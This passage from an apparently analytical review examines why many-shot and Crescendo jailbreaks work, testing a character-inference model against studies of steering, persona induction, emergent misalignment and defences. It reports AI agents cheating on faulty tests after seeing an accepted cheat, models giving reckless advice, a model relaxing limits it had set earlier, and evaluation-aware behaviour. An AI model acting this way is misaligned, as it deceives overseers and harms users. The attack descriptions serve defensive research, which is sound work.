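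The layout of the text mattered at least as much. When Li and colleagues put sixteen new flips on their own line, Llama's prediction moved nearly twice as far as an ideal updater's would, but when they added the same flips to the end of the old line, the prediction did not move at all. A single value of α can't describe both cases. A value that fits a prompt whose examples all share one format may still fail in a conversation that mixes questions, stories and instructions.

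The undercounting also disappeared in the models that Li and colleagues let reason in text before answering. These models wrote down the totals and answered from them, and 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67. The personality tests measured immediate one-word answers, so the discount in those tests may not apply to an assistant that reasons before it replies.

### A different tail from the 2024 power law

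The formula makes a prediction about long prompts that conflicts with the measurements it drew on. The NLL of an answer that fits the persona is

NLL = log(1 + e^(−log odds))

Well past the crossover, and without steering, this becomes

NLL ≈ e^(−b) × e^(−γN^(1−α))

This is a stretched exponential. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, because N has an exponent below one, but it eventually falls faster than any power law. With the same numbers as before:

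| Examples | NLL | Divided by, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 | |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 256 | 0.018 | 38 |
| 1,024 | 0.000006 | about 3,000 |

The factor would be constant under a power law with no floor, which needs log odds that grow only as the logarithm of N.

The derivation in the paper's appendix is therefore inconsistent. To calculate the discount, it assumes that each example's NLL follows a power law, but the resulting formula gives a different curve for that NLL. The discount is better seen as a convenient way to slow the growth of evidence than as a consequence of the power law.

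The personality tests could hardly have revealed the conflict because they compared probabilities. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% look almost the same, although their NLLs differ by a factor of a hundred. An average over questions of unequal difficulty could also follow a power law even if each question followed its own stretched exponential, as happens with repeated sampling.

### Whether the belief is about a character

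The formula also works when the model's belief is about what labels mean rather than who is speaking. In one test, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama sentences of financial news to label as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the three labels switched around. The model had to learn the new meanings from examples, and the steering direction ran from the usual meanings to the switched ones. Llama needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the correlation between prediction and behaviour was nearly as high, at 0.96.

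Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, applied nearly the same formula to layouts of words, which are even less like a character. They arranged sixteen common nouns in a grid or a ring and gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to predict a possible next word. The fitted prior was stronger against the grid, which has 24 connections to the ring's 16, as if the more complicated layout required more evidence. When the text mixed sequences from both layouts, both appeared in the model's activations, in perpendicular directions.

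The model could have done part of this task by copying which word tends to follow which. To test this, Kowalyshyn and colleagues inserted activations from a run on one layout into a run on the other. In the later layers, this raised the scores even of neighbouring words that had not appeared side by side in the second text, which copying from that text can't explain. Steering hardly affected these scores, which rose in later layers than the scores of pairs the text did contain. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying work in parallel. If the same formula describes a process that is partly copying, its success on personality questions cannot rule out copying there.

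Yes/no answers also reveal little about character. The examples, the final question and the steering direction all came from the same kind of question. As in the 2024 tests, a model could do well just by picking the callous option each time, and steering could strengthen that rule directly. Each set of questions tested only its own trait. A character with a psychopathic personality should also behave differently when asked for advice or given a task, but these tests did not measure that.

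### Where steering departs from the theory

Steering had no clear effect on Microsoft's phi-4-mini. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this model may represent beliefs non-linearly, that their method may have found a poor direction, or that the model may not represent some of the traits at all. All of these are possible, but because a failure can be explained in so many ways, the theory is little help in predicting which models steering will work on.

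Even in models that steer well, the shift is linear only over a limited range. For Llama, the formula held at steering strengths between about −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two sets about nihilism. Stronger steering brought the answers back towards 50%, even after a very long run of examples. A real change of prior would not do this, because a stronger prior for the persona should only make its answers more likely. Presumably, strong steering moves the activations so far from their normal range that later layers can no longer use them.

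In Llama, the direction computed for a persona changed abruptly once a single example came before the question. This result is harder to dismiss, because if a persona corresponds to one direction, that direction should stay about the same however many examples come first. When scaled to the same length, directions computed after one or more examples also had a weaker effect than the one computed without examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained.

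The results of Li and colleagues bear more directly on whether steering changes a belief. They computed a direction from records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. In one set of tests, they applied it at every token, as in the belief dynamics experiments. This shifted Llama 3.1 8B's log odds by a constant amount, as the theory predicts, but in Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew as the model saw new flips. In Qwen3-8B, steering also cut the model's response to sixteen new flips from 0.67 to 0.10, where 1 would mean that its prediction changed as much as the share of heads did. The effects of examples and steering therefore don't simply add up in every model, although these tests used coin flips, not personalities.

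Li and colleagues also applied the direction only once, at the last few tokens of a record. This changed Llama 3.1 8B's prediction about as much as a real difference between records would. But after sixteen new flips, at most 12% of the change remained, compared with 42% for a real record. A neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the change. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, while Qwen3.8-27B kept the change at least as well as it kept the effect of a real record.

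Under Bayes' rule, a prior that evidence had outweighed would still leave a trace, but in the two smaller models the single push left almost none. Li and colleagues propose that a model works out its answer afresh from the text in front of it, rather than storing a running total of the evidence. If the text doesn't support a push, nothing restores the push's effect. Steering at every token succeeds because the researcher keeps reapplying it.

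This is compatible with character inference, but it would mean that the model reconstructs the character from the transcript at each reply. Bad examples would keep their influence only while they remained in the context and the model still attended to them.

### From example counts to conversations

The largest model that either group steered has 70 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not give outsiders for their best systems, so Li and colleagues could test GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 only through their replies. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the effects of examples and steering add together in models like these.

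The formula is harder to apply to conversations because it counts examples, and a conversation has no natural unit to count. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to ordinary prose. The researchers had a model rate short stories after each sentence for how happy, sad, angry or frightening the story was so far. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. A hero's fall into a hole could undo the effect of several cheerful sentences, and a rescue could reverse the change. The researchers could steer the ratings and predict them from the model's activations, but they did not fit the N^(1−α) curve because, they explain, the weight of evidence varies too much from one piece of text to another to model its growth directly.

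Evidence about a speaker is probably just as uneven within a single reply. In the role-play texts that G. tested, the gap in surprisal between a plain prompt and the prompt that had assigned the role was widest at the opening words and faded over several dozen tokens. (The measure was a running average, so an early gap would shrink gradually even if the model had adjusted at once.)

In a many-shot prompt, the attacker can give every example about the same amount of evidence. In a Crescendo attack, though, the first nine turns might reveal little about the character who is replying and the tenth a great deal. To apply the belief dynamics model to Crescendo, researchers would have to measure how far each turn moves the log odds rather than just count the turns.

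## Whether examples of one fault bring out others

In most of the experiments so far, the final question was on the same subject as the examples, so the model could have been either inferring a character or copying a pattern. Changing the subject helps distinguish the two. Faults tend to go together in people, so if bigoted examples change the character a model infers, they should also make it more likely to deceive. If the model is copying a pattern, the examples should have less effect as the final request becomes less like them.

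### Narrow and varied examples

Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0, using final requests from the deception category. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but it worked about as well with examples from all the categories except deception as it did with examples of deception. They found the same pattern for most of the categories they tested.

The failure with discrimination examples is still compatible with character inference under Bayes' rule, because some characters have only one fault. Suppose the candidates are the ordinary Assistant, a character who complies with everything, and three narrow characters who each comply with one category of harmful request and otherwise behave well. Relative to the Assistant, the prior odds are 1 to 1000 for the character who complies with everything and 1 to 100 for each narrow character. As before, an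 example is 1.5 times as likely under any character who would comply with the request in it as under the Assistant.

| Character | Before any examples | After 24 examples of discrimination | After 8 examples from each of three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Assistant | 97% | 0.5% | 5% |
| One of the narrow characters | 3% | 90% | 4% |
| Complies with everything | 0.1% | 9% | 90% |

Only the last character would help with a deceptive request. Examples of discrimination raise the probability of the bigot and the general villain by the same factor, so the bigot stays ten times as likely as the villain, and the villain's probability never rises above one in eleven, however many examples the attacker adds. If the examples are varied, each narrow character can explain only a third of them.

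But a mixed prompt may simply be more similar to the final request, as may the varied examples that Zhang and colleagues used. A fair comparison would use narrow and varied prompts equally similar to that request. It would also try each of the other categories alone, since one of them might carry over to deception just as well as the whole mixture does.

Even in a fair comparison, transfer between kinds of harmful request can't show that the model has inferred a character who complies with everything, because a rule to answer every request would predict the same behaviour. A better test would use faults that have little in common except that the same sort of person tends to have them.

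### From reckless advice to unrelated questions

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on one narrow fault, can also arise from examples in a prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Afonin and colleagues with showing this and tests what it depends on. Each prompt contained eight examples of reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions. Of these questions, 35 had nothing to do with money, physical danger, medicine, crime or people in distress. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and human raters who did not know which condition each answer came from largely agreed with it.

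Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 31% of the time with the financial examples and 32% with the sports examples. On the 35 unrelated questions, the rates were 29% and 31%. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for instance, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. The only thing this answer has in common with the investment examples is the recklessness of the person answering.

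The effect depended heavily on how Liu and colleagues presented the advice. They gave Gemini one set of eight financial answers in several forms:

| Form of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, ending with an unanswered question | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
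| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Excerpts from documents | 0% |
| The same excerpts, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0% |

Reading harmful text was clearly not enough, which fits the prediction that it matters who is speaking, since a document is evidence about its author rather than the Assistant. The prediction fits much less well with another result from Liu and colleagues, who also put the advice into a real chat history as the assistant's own earlier turns. If Gemini were updating on the Assistant's past behaviour, these turns should have been the best evidence. Yet without an instruction to continue the pattern, at most 5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 53% to 68% on the same test questions when it was given question-and-answer examples.

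Perhaps Gemini treated the examples as an implied instruction. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following would explain much of what they found, since a model following a pattern would do harm only if the pattern was harmful. When they told Gemini to continue in the style of safe advice, none of its answers were misaligned. Still, the model has to extract something as general as an attitude to apply a pattern of financial advice to a question about loneliness. A direct description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, was about as effective at producing misaligned answers as the financial documents with an instruction to imitate them.

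Beyond eight examples, adding more made misaligned answers less common, the opposite of what happens in many-shot jailbreaking. Two financial examples produced misaligned answers 41% of the time and eight did so 40% of the time, but the rate fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64, as Gemini refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this comparison, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt may be responsible. But if the result holds, accumulating evidence for a reckless character can't fully explain the model's behavior. A longer run of bad advice may also make it more obvious that someone is trying to manipulate the model.

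Reckless examples can bring out unrelated faults in some models, but they hardly affected most of the others tested. With the financial examples, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 less than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each in each condition. A range of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples.

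### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Leaving misbehaviour out of the examples rules out resemblance even better. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalization*, gave models up to 32 questions and answers about the life of Adolf Hitler, such as where he was born and what music he liked. No single answer identified him or expressed a political opinion. They then asked each model who it was and, separately, five open questions on other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

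Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always after fifteen. Its average alignment score on the open questions, as judged by another model, fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from 91 to 74, because the persona made little difference on many of them. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The belief dynamics formula fitted Llama's S-shaped curve well.

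If a model were only copying a pattern of harmless answers, it should produce more harmless answers. To get from a taste in music to views on how to rule the world, a model has to infer a person who holds both. Three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, barely changed the model's persona even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues conclude that examples change the persona only if they point to a coherent character who is well represented in the training text.

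Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended this to nine personas and thirteen models. It took three to ten facts about a persona for models to adopt its identity half the time. Models given facts about harmful figures expressed those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time, while facts about harmless figures led to almost no misalignment. The harmless figures serve as a control. If the models misbehaved merely because an unusual prompt had weakened their training, facts about them should have had the same effect.

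It is less clear that the result applies to jailbreaks. The model may use the examples to work out whom the user wants it to play, and then play that character. Berczi and colleagues report early signs that this sometimes happens, since some replies show awareness that the model is imitating someone and others do not. In the replies that show awareness, the model has inferred a character from the examples, but the Assistant may still be present and playing that character.

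*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes a test whose examples do not even suggest a famous name. Radmard (2025) prompted a model to give either good or dangerous advice, then asked it nonsense questions, such as ones about whistling teaspoons, and recorded whether it leaned towards yes or no. Radmard then started a new conversation and supplied only a selection of these questions with their answers. In Mistral Small 24B, the dangerous persona's answers generally made unsafe advice more likely than random answers to the same questions did, and the effect extended across categories of safety question.

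These yes/no answers do not resemble unsafe advice, so this is good evidence that a model can infer something about a speaker from very indirect clues. But Radmard chose the questions that best distinguished the personas and measured small shifts in the probability of prepared answers. When Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes/no answers, leaving only the dangerous advice in the context, the effect in Mistral reversed. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed, and its financial advice was hardly affected. Radmard suggests that Mistral may have become defensive after seeing advice it had no reason to give, but this is a guess.

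### How much of the character the model takes on

A model can claim to be a villain without behaving like one. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured the two separately with 30 test items. After 32 biographical examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, but when they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused in the usual words of an assistant. When they instructed GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort in a short system prompt (text that developers place before the conversation), it answered in character and gave the advice.

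In tests by Berczi and colleagues, models often adopted an identity without changing their behaviour much, but their behaviour never changed greatly unless they also adopted the identity. We would expect this if the character affects the behaviour, but all the tests were designed to induce a persona, so they could not have shown whether misbehaviour can arise in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved from its usual persona when given examples, which the researchers think is probably because Anthropic's training makes it resistant.

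For jailbreaks, whether a model refuses matters more than what it calls itself. Biographical facts seem able to change a model's name for itself, and to some extent its opinions, without changing its refusals. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests directly demonstrate compliance, so they might weaken refusals when biographical facts don't. But these examples also resemble the final request, so their success would be weaker evidence that the model had inferred a character.

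Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a similar gap in a model's activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then had Llama 3.3 70B take on historical characters and gave it false statements the characters would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. Neither a persona prompt nor up to 32 biographical facts did much to make the model represent these statements as true, even though it asserted them in character.

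Fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples in a historical character's voice had a similarly small effect. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, it moved the character's false beliefs by 0.05. Fine-tuning the same model on bad medical advice made it emergently misaligned and moved statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators by 0.28. This version gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, so the internal change was larger than its behaviour suggested. When challenged, it defended false statements 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the versions fine-tuned on historical characters.

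Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly changes a model's view of the world. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the historical characters weren't malicious and the two tests used different false statements. A more informative test would apply the probe to a model that reckless examples in the prompt had made misaligned. Until someone does this, we don't know whether in-context misbehaviour only selects a persona, as in-context role-play seems to, or also changes the model's view of the world.

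The evidence that emergent misalignment involves a persona also comes mostly from fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal features before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the broad misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) question whether the resulting persona is consistent.

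Examples in a prompt can also counteract fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then gave it examples that answered similar questions in the character of an AI assistant. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning through the training data, but only 14% after five. We would expect this if training sets the prior and examples supply the evidence, because a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn.

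### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, can see bad examples even when no attacker supplies them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one visible test that was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

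The habit of cheating carried over to new problems. In one experiment, agents worked on a first problem and then, in the same conversation, on a second one with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So most of the carry-over depended on the conversation itself, as it would if the model inferred how to behave from its context each time.

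The agents may have carried over a new view of their own character ("I am the sort of agent that cheats") or a new view of the rules ("cheating is allowed here"). Several of Vaid's controls support the second explanation. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier work, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate. If agents were updating on their own character, their own work should have had the most influence. With the code unchanged, a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. A sentence explaining that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

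The agents often gave the acceptance as a reason for copying in their written reasoning. Vaid also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the score was 0.49 after the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, and a probe for permission could not have detected a change of character.

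Permission doesn't fully explain the copying either, because most agents still copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Vaid points out that the record also showed the agents code that passed the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. The models also differed. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

The second problem offered the same opportunity to cheat as the first, so the carry-over shows that the agents kept cheating on a new problem, not that cheating led to other faults. To test for a change of character, a researcher could take agents that had just copied an accepted cheat and give them a chance to misbehave in an unrelated way, such as lying to a customer. Having seen the cheat accepted would give them no reason to think lying was allowed, so an agent that had only learned what the tests allowed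 should stay honest with the customer.

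## What training and warnings change

Defences against many-shot jailbreaking also test explanations of why the attack works. If a chat model weighs evidence about who is speaking, a developer can make a harmful speaker less probable from the start, make each bad example count for less, or add evidence against such a speaker. Each should change the curve differently. Anil and colleagues tried several kinds of training and two additions to the prompt. The simplest, a short written warning, had by far the clearest effect.

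### Training raised the intercept

The researchers first tested ordinary post-training. At several points during supervised training, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well, they measured the probability the model gave to prepared harmful answers after different numbers of examples. As training went on, the intercept of the power law rose, so a harmful reply to a request with no examples became less probable. The exponent did not fall, so each doubling of the number of examples still cut the negative log-likelihood (NLL) by the same factor.

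Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the model learned to give a good final answer after one to ten example questions and answers, whether harmless or harmful. In the reinforcement learning version, which used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, many-shot prompts of up to ten examples replaced the usual harmful requests, and the model was penalized for complying. When they tested with about 30 examples, the result was the same. The intercept had risen but the exponent had hardly changed, even after supervised training on about a billion tokens.

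On logarithmic axes, the curves before and after training are roughly parallel. It looks as if training lowers the compliant character's prior probability but leaves each example as informative as before. (The fits by Arora and colleagues to Llama before and after post-training also gave a lower prior, though other parameters changed too.) After enough supervised training, examples of good behaviour no longer made good answers more probable, as we would expect if the Assistant character's probability were already close to one. But the same would happen if the model had only learned how the good answers were worded.

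Safety training on short prompts only could produce much the same result. A model that had learned to refuse only in short dialogues would more often refuse requests with no examples before them, which raises the intercept, but its training would not have changed how it learns from a long run of examples. This explains the first experiment well but is less convincing for the second, where training included prompts of up to ten examples. If length were the only problem, the curve should have flattened over the first ten examples and fallen only after that, and Anil and colleagues report no such bend.

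However, their measure may have hidden a change. The harmful answers in the second experiment had NLLs of nearly 300, and most of that total depends on wording. Harmful examples could therefore keep lowering the NLL even if the model had become less willing to comply. Training does little to prevent this, because once a model nearly always gives the good answer, there is almost no benefit in making one particular harmful answer even rarer. A constant exponent therefore doesn't prove that the model's willingness to comply kept rising at the old rate. Success rates would have been a more direct test, but Anil and colleagues report only NLLs for the retrained models.

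The cause of the rise in the intercept is uncertain for a similar reason. During reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts, the NLL of good answers also rose, probably because the model's wording had moved away from that of the prepared answers. The same shift would raise the NLL of harmful answers. Anil and colleagues largely ruled out another cause. Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme, so that unlikely answers become even less likely, but adjusting for this on the insult questions removed only a small part of the rise.

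### Twenty refusals and a warning

For the other two defences, Anil and colleagues left Claude 2.0's weights unchanged and added text to prompts containing 8 to 205 harmful examples. One defence put 20 other harmful questions before the attack, each followed by a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written. The other warned the model, in a paragraph before the attack, that the coming question might be a trick to make it act against its core values, and that it could refuse. A sentence after the final question reminded the model to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles.

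| Defence against 205 examples | Successful attacks | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | |
| 20 refusals | 54% | −0.3 |
| Warning | 2% | −4.3 |

(Anil and colleagues describe the 256 test questions in one place as coming from the deception category and in another as coming from all four categories. The 61% fits the second description better, since success at 205 examples in their main tests was 73% for deception and averaged 59% over all four.)

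The refusals had far less effect than the simplest arithmetic predicts. In the worked example of the first section, a refusal was fifty times more likely from the Assistant than from the compliant character, which shifts the log odds by 3.9. If each of the 20 refusals had shifted them by even a tenth of that, success would have dropped from 61% to below 0.1%. Instead, each shifted them by about 0.014, hardly more than the 0.01 that each late harmful example added in the deception tests. Averaging over requests of different difficulty makes such shifts look smaller than they are, but probably not by this much.

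A model that averaged its examples, like the attention head in the toy model, would come closer to the observed result. Refusals made up 20 of the 225 examples, or 9%, and reducing success by 9% would have lowered it from 61% to 56%. The order may also have mattered, because all the refusals came first and a model that gives more weight to recent evidence would have discounted them. A model might also reasonably infer that a speaker who refuses 20 times and then complies 205 times has given in. Moving the refusals to the end would test whether order matters. If it does, the refusals should reduce success much more than they did at the start, whereas plain averaging predicts no difference.

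The warning shifted the log odds about 15 times as far as the refusals did. On the character-inference view, the warning's paragraph and sentence could outweigh 205 examples if they were much stronger evidence about the speaker. The warning addresses someone with core values and principles, which fits the Assistant but not a character who will answer anything. It could also make the examples themselves less informative. If someone is trying to trick the model, a run of fabricated answers is likely whichever character is about to reply, so the likelihood ratio of each example moves towards one. Bayes' rule allows either effect, and neither requires the model to count the examples differently when there is no warning.

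But the warning may simply have worked as an instruction. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and Claude 2.0's prompt ended with a reminder to check the request against its principles. The model could have followed that reminder without estimating who was speaking. The same ambiguity affects Liu and colleagues' finding that Gemini gave no misaligned answers when a label presented the reckless advice as bad examples. Gemini could have treated the label as an instruction or as a sign that the advice was not evidence about the Assistant.

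Longer prompts would show whether the warning offsets the examples' effect by a fixed amount or eliminates it. If the warning subtracts a fixed 4.3 units, and further examples keep adding 0.01 each, about 430 more examples would bring success back to 61%. If it eliminates the examples' effect, adding more wouldn't help. Success stayed low at every length Anil and colleagues tried, which is compatible with both possibilities. To find out whether the warning works as an instruction, a researcher could replace it with a passage that describes the Assistant's principles but doesn't tell the model to do anything.

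Neither defence is necessarily ready to use. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affects ordinary requests, and a model that is constantly warned about tricks might refuse harmless ones.

### A later study that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with training a year later. They combined two defences for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of which changes the input. Chat models receive conversations with special markers that show who wrote each turn, and a company that hosts a model can remove those markers from anything a user types. An attacker who invents a conversation history then has to make up labels for its speakers.

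The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 prompts. Some were many-shot attacks of 8 to 65 examples that ended with a good answer. Half of these attacks used the real markers and half used made-up labels. The rest of the prompts were normal conversations, plus a few number puzzles meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples. Training reinforced only the good final answer in each attack, not the bad answers before it.

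This time the slope did change. Compared with removing the markers alone, adding fine-tuning made the slope about 40% shallower on one set of harmful requests, and flat or slightly reversed on the other three test sets. Ackerman and Panickssery also had other models judge the replies at the longest prompts they used, which contained 48 examples, or 28 for one of the sets. These are the shares of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

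| Test set | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Removing the markers was enough to stop nearly all the harmful answers. This fits the prediction that the same words count for less when they look like something the user typed. However, Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing the markers helped partly because the model was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. In the 2024 study, changing the labels altered the intercept but not the exponent. Anil and colleagues also found from a model's activations that, over the first few exchanges, it came to represent arbitrary labels much as it represented the real ones. A more capable model may therefore work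 out from context which speaker is supposed to be the assistant.

Fine-tuning didn't noticeably harm ordinary in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with up to 64 examples, each a row of ones and zeros followed by a row of the words "odds" and "evens". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to learn the rule from the examples, and it did so as well as before. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful, and its score on a general test of conversation did not change significantly. In long harmless conversations, though, the judges more often preferred the original model's replies, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed the model's style.

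Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the fall in the exponent to the made-up labels in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. But they also trained on much longer attacks than Anil and colleagues, who trained on up to 10 examples and tested on about 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful answers and 65 insults, and never tested more than 48. Their model never faced a longer attack than those it had trained on, so we don't know whether the curve would stay flat beyond that length. They give its context window as 8,192 tokens, although Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples on the set of requests where some slope remained.

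In terms of Bayes' rule, this fine-tuning reduced both the prior and the weight of each example. The model may have learned that a dialogue supplied by a user is not evidence about the Assistant, or it may have learned to recognise many-shot attacks and respond properly to them. The rows of ones and zeros can't distinguish these possibilities because they look nothing like an attack. A more informative test would be whether the fine-tuned model still picks up a harmless trait, such as pomposity, from an invented assistant. If it does, it has probably learned to recognise attacks rather than to disregard invented speakers in general.

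Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to mark who had written each part of the text by adding directions to the model's activations. These directions stood for the user, the assistant, or text that the model recognised as its own. If the attack works because the model mistakes the invented assistant's lines for its own, relabelling those lines internally should help. Every version either had too little effect or also disrupted normal processing. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the model may have treated the unfamiliar directions as noise, even in the versions that included training to use them.

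### Deployed models in late 2026

It is hard to tell how current models would do on the same curves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes many safety tests, but its table of contents lists none for many-shot jailbreaking and mentions long prompts only under capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful examples still affected GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, but their tests stopped at 12 examples.

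Classifiers outside the model now provide part of the protection by checking exchanges and blocking dangerous ones. In July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Outside testers have since had little success against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. According to Anthropic, one group spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, and another group's automated attacker got useful information for only 2 of 200 harmful or borderline queries. These results matter for safety but not much for the argument about characters, because a classifier can block a dangerous reply even if the model has become entirely compliant.

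People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported in June that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something harmful, and that the posts did not show this.

The multi-turn tests in the system card are more relevant, because Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards. Its experts wrote descriptions of users with particular aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played those users, often moving gradually towards something harmful. A conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the tests on the bare model and again with the system prompt from its claude.ai site, which includes safety instructions:

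| Subject | Passed, no system prompt | Passed, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

As with the warning in 2024, text outside the conversation made a large difference on two of the subjects. In July, Anthropic had reported that safety instructions also improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The prompt brought no gain on elections, which suggests that it helps mainly where it gives specific instructions. For example, Anthropic had added wording on self-harm before launch to correct a weakness its experts had found. A general reminder of the Assistant's character should have helped on all three subjects, although elections had less room for improvement.

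A model may also behave differently with a simulated user if it realises that the conversation is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) highlights a figure from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from a separate audit of the model's behaviour, its internal state suggested that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

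Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. On the character-inference view, setting the limit should have counted as evidence that the model was playing the Assistant, and so made the next jailbreak attempt less likely to succeed. But each conversation receives only one verdict, so the scores don't show at which turn the model complied, or whether it would have complied with the same request at the start.

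## Crescendo: escalation or repeated attempts?

In Crescendo, the attacker moves towards a harmful request in small steps and can try again after each refusal. If the steps matter, the early turns may be shifting the model's estimate of who is speaking. If the retries matter more, the attack may succeed mostly because one of many attempts happens to work, as in repeated sampling.

### The attack in 2024

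Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack starts harmlessly and relies on the model's own replies. The attacker rarely states the real goal, so a filter that checks only the user's messages has little to block.

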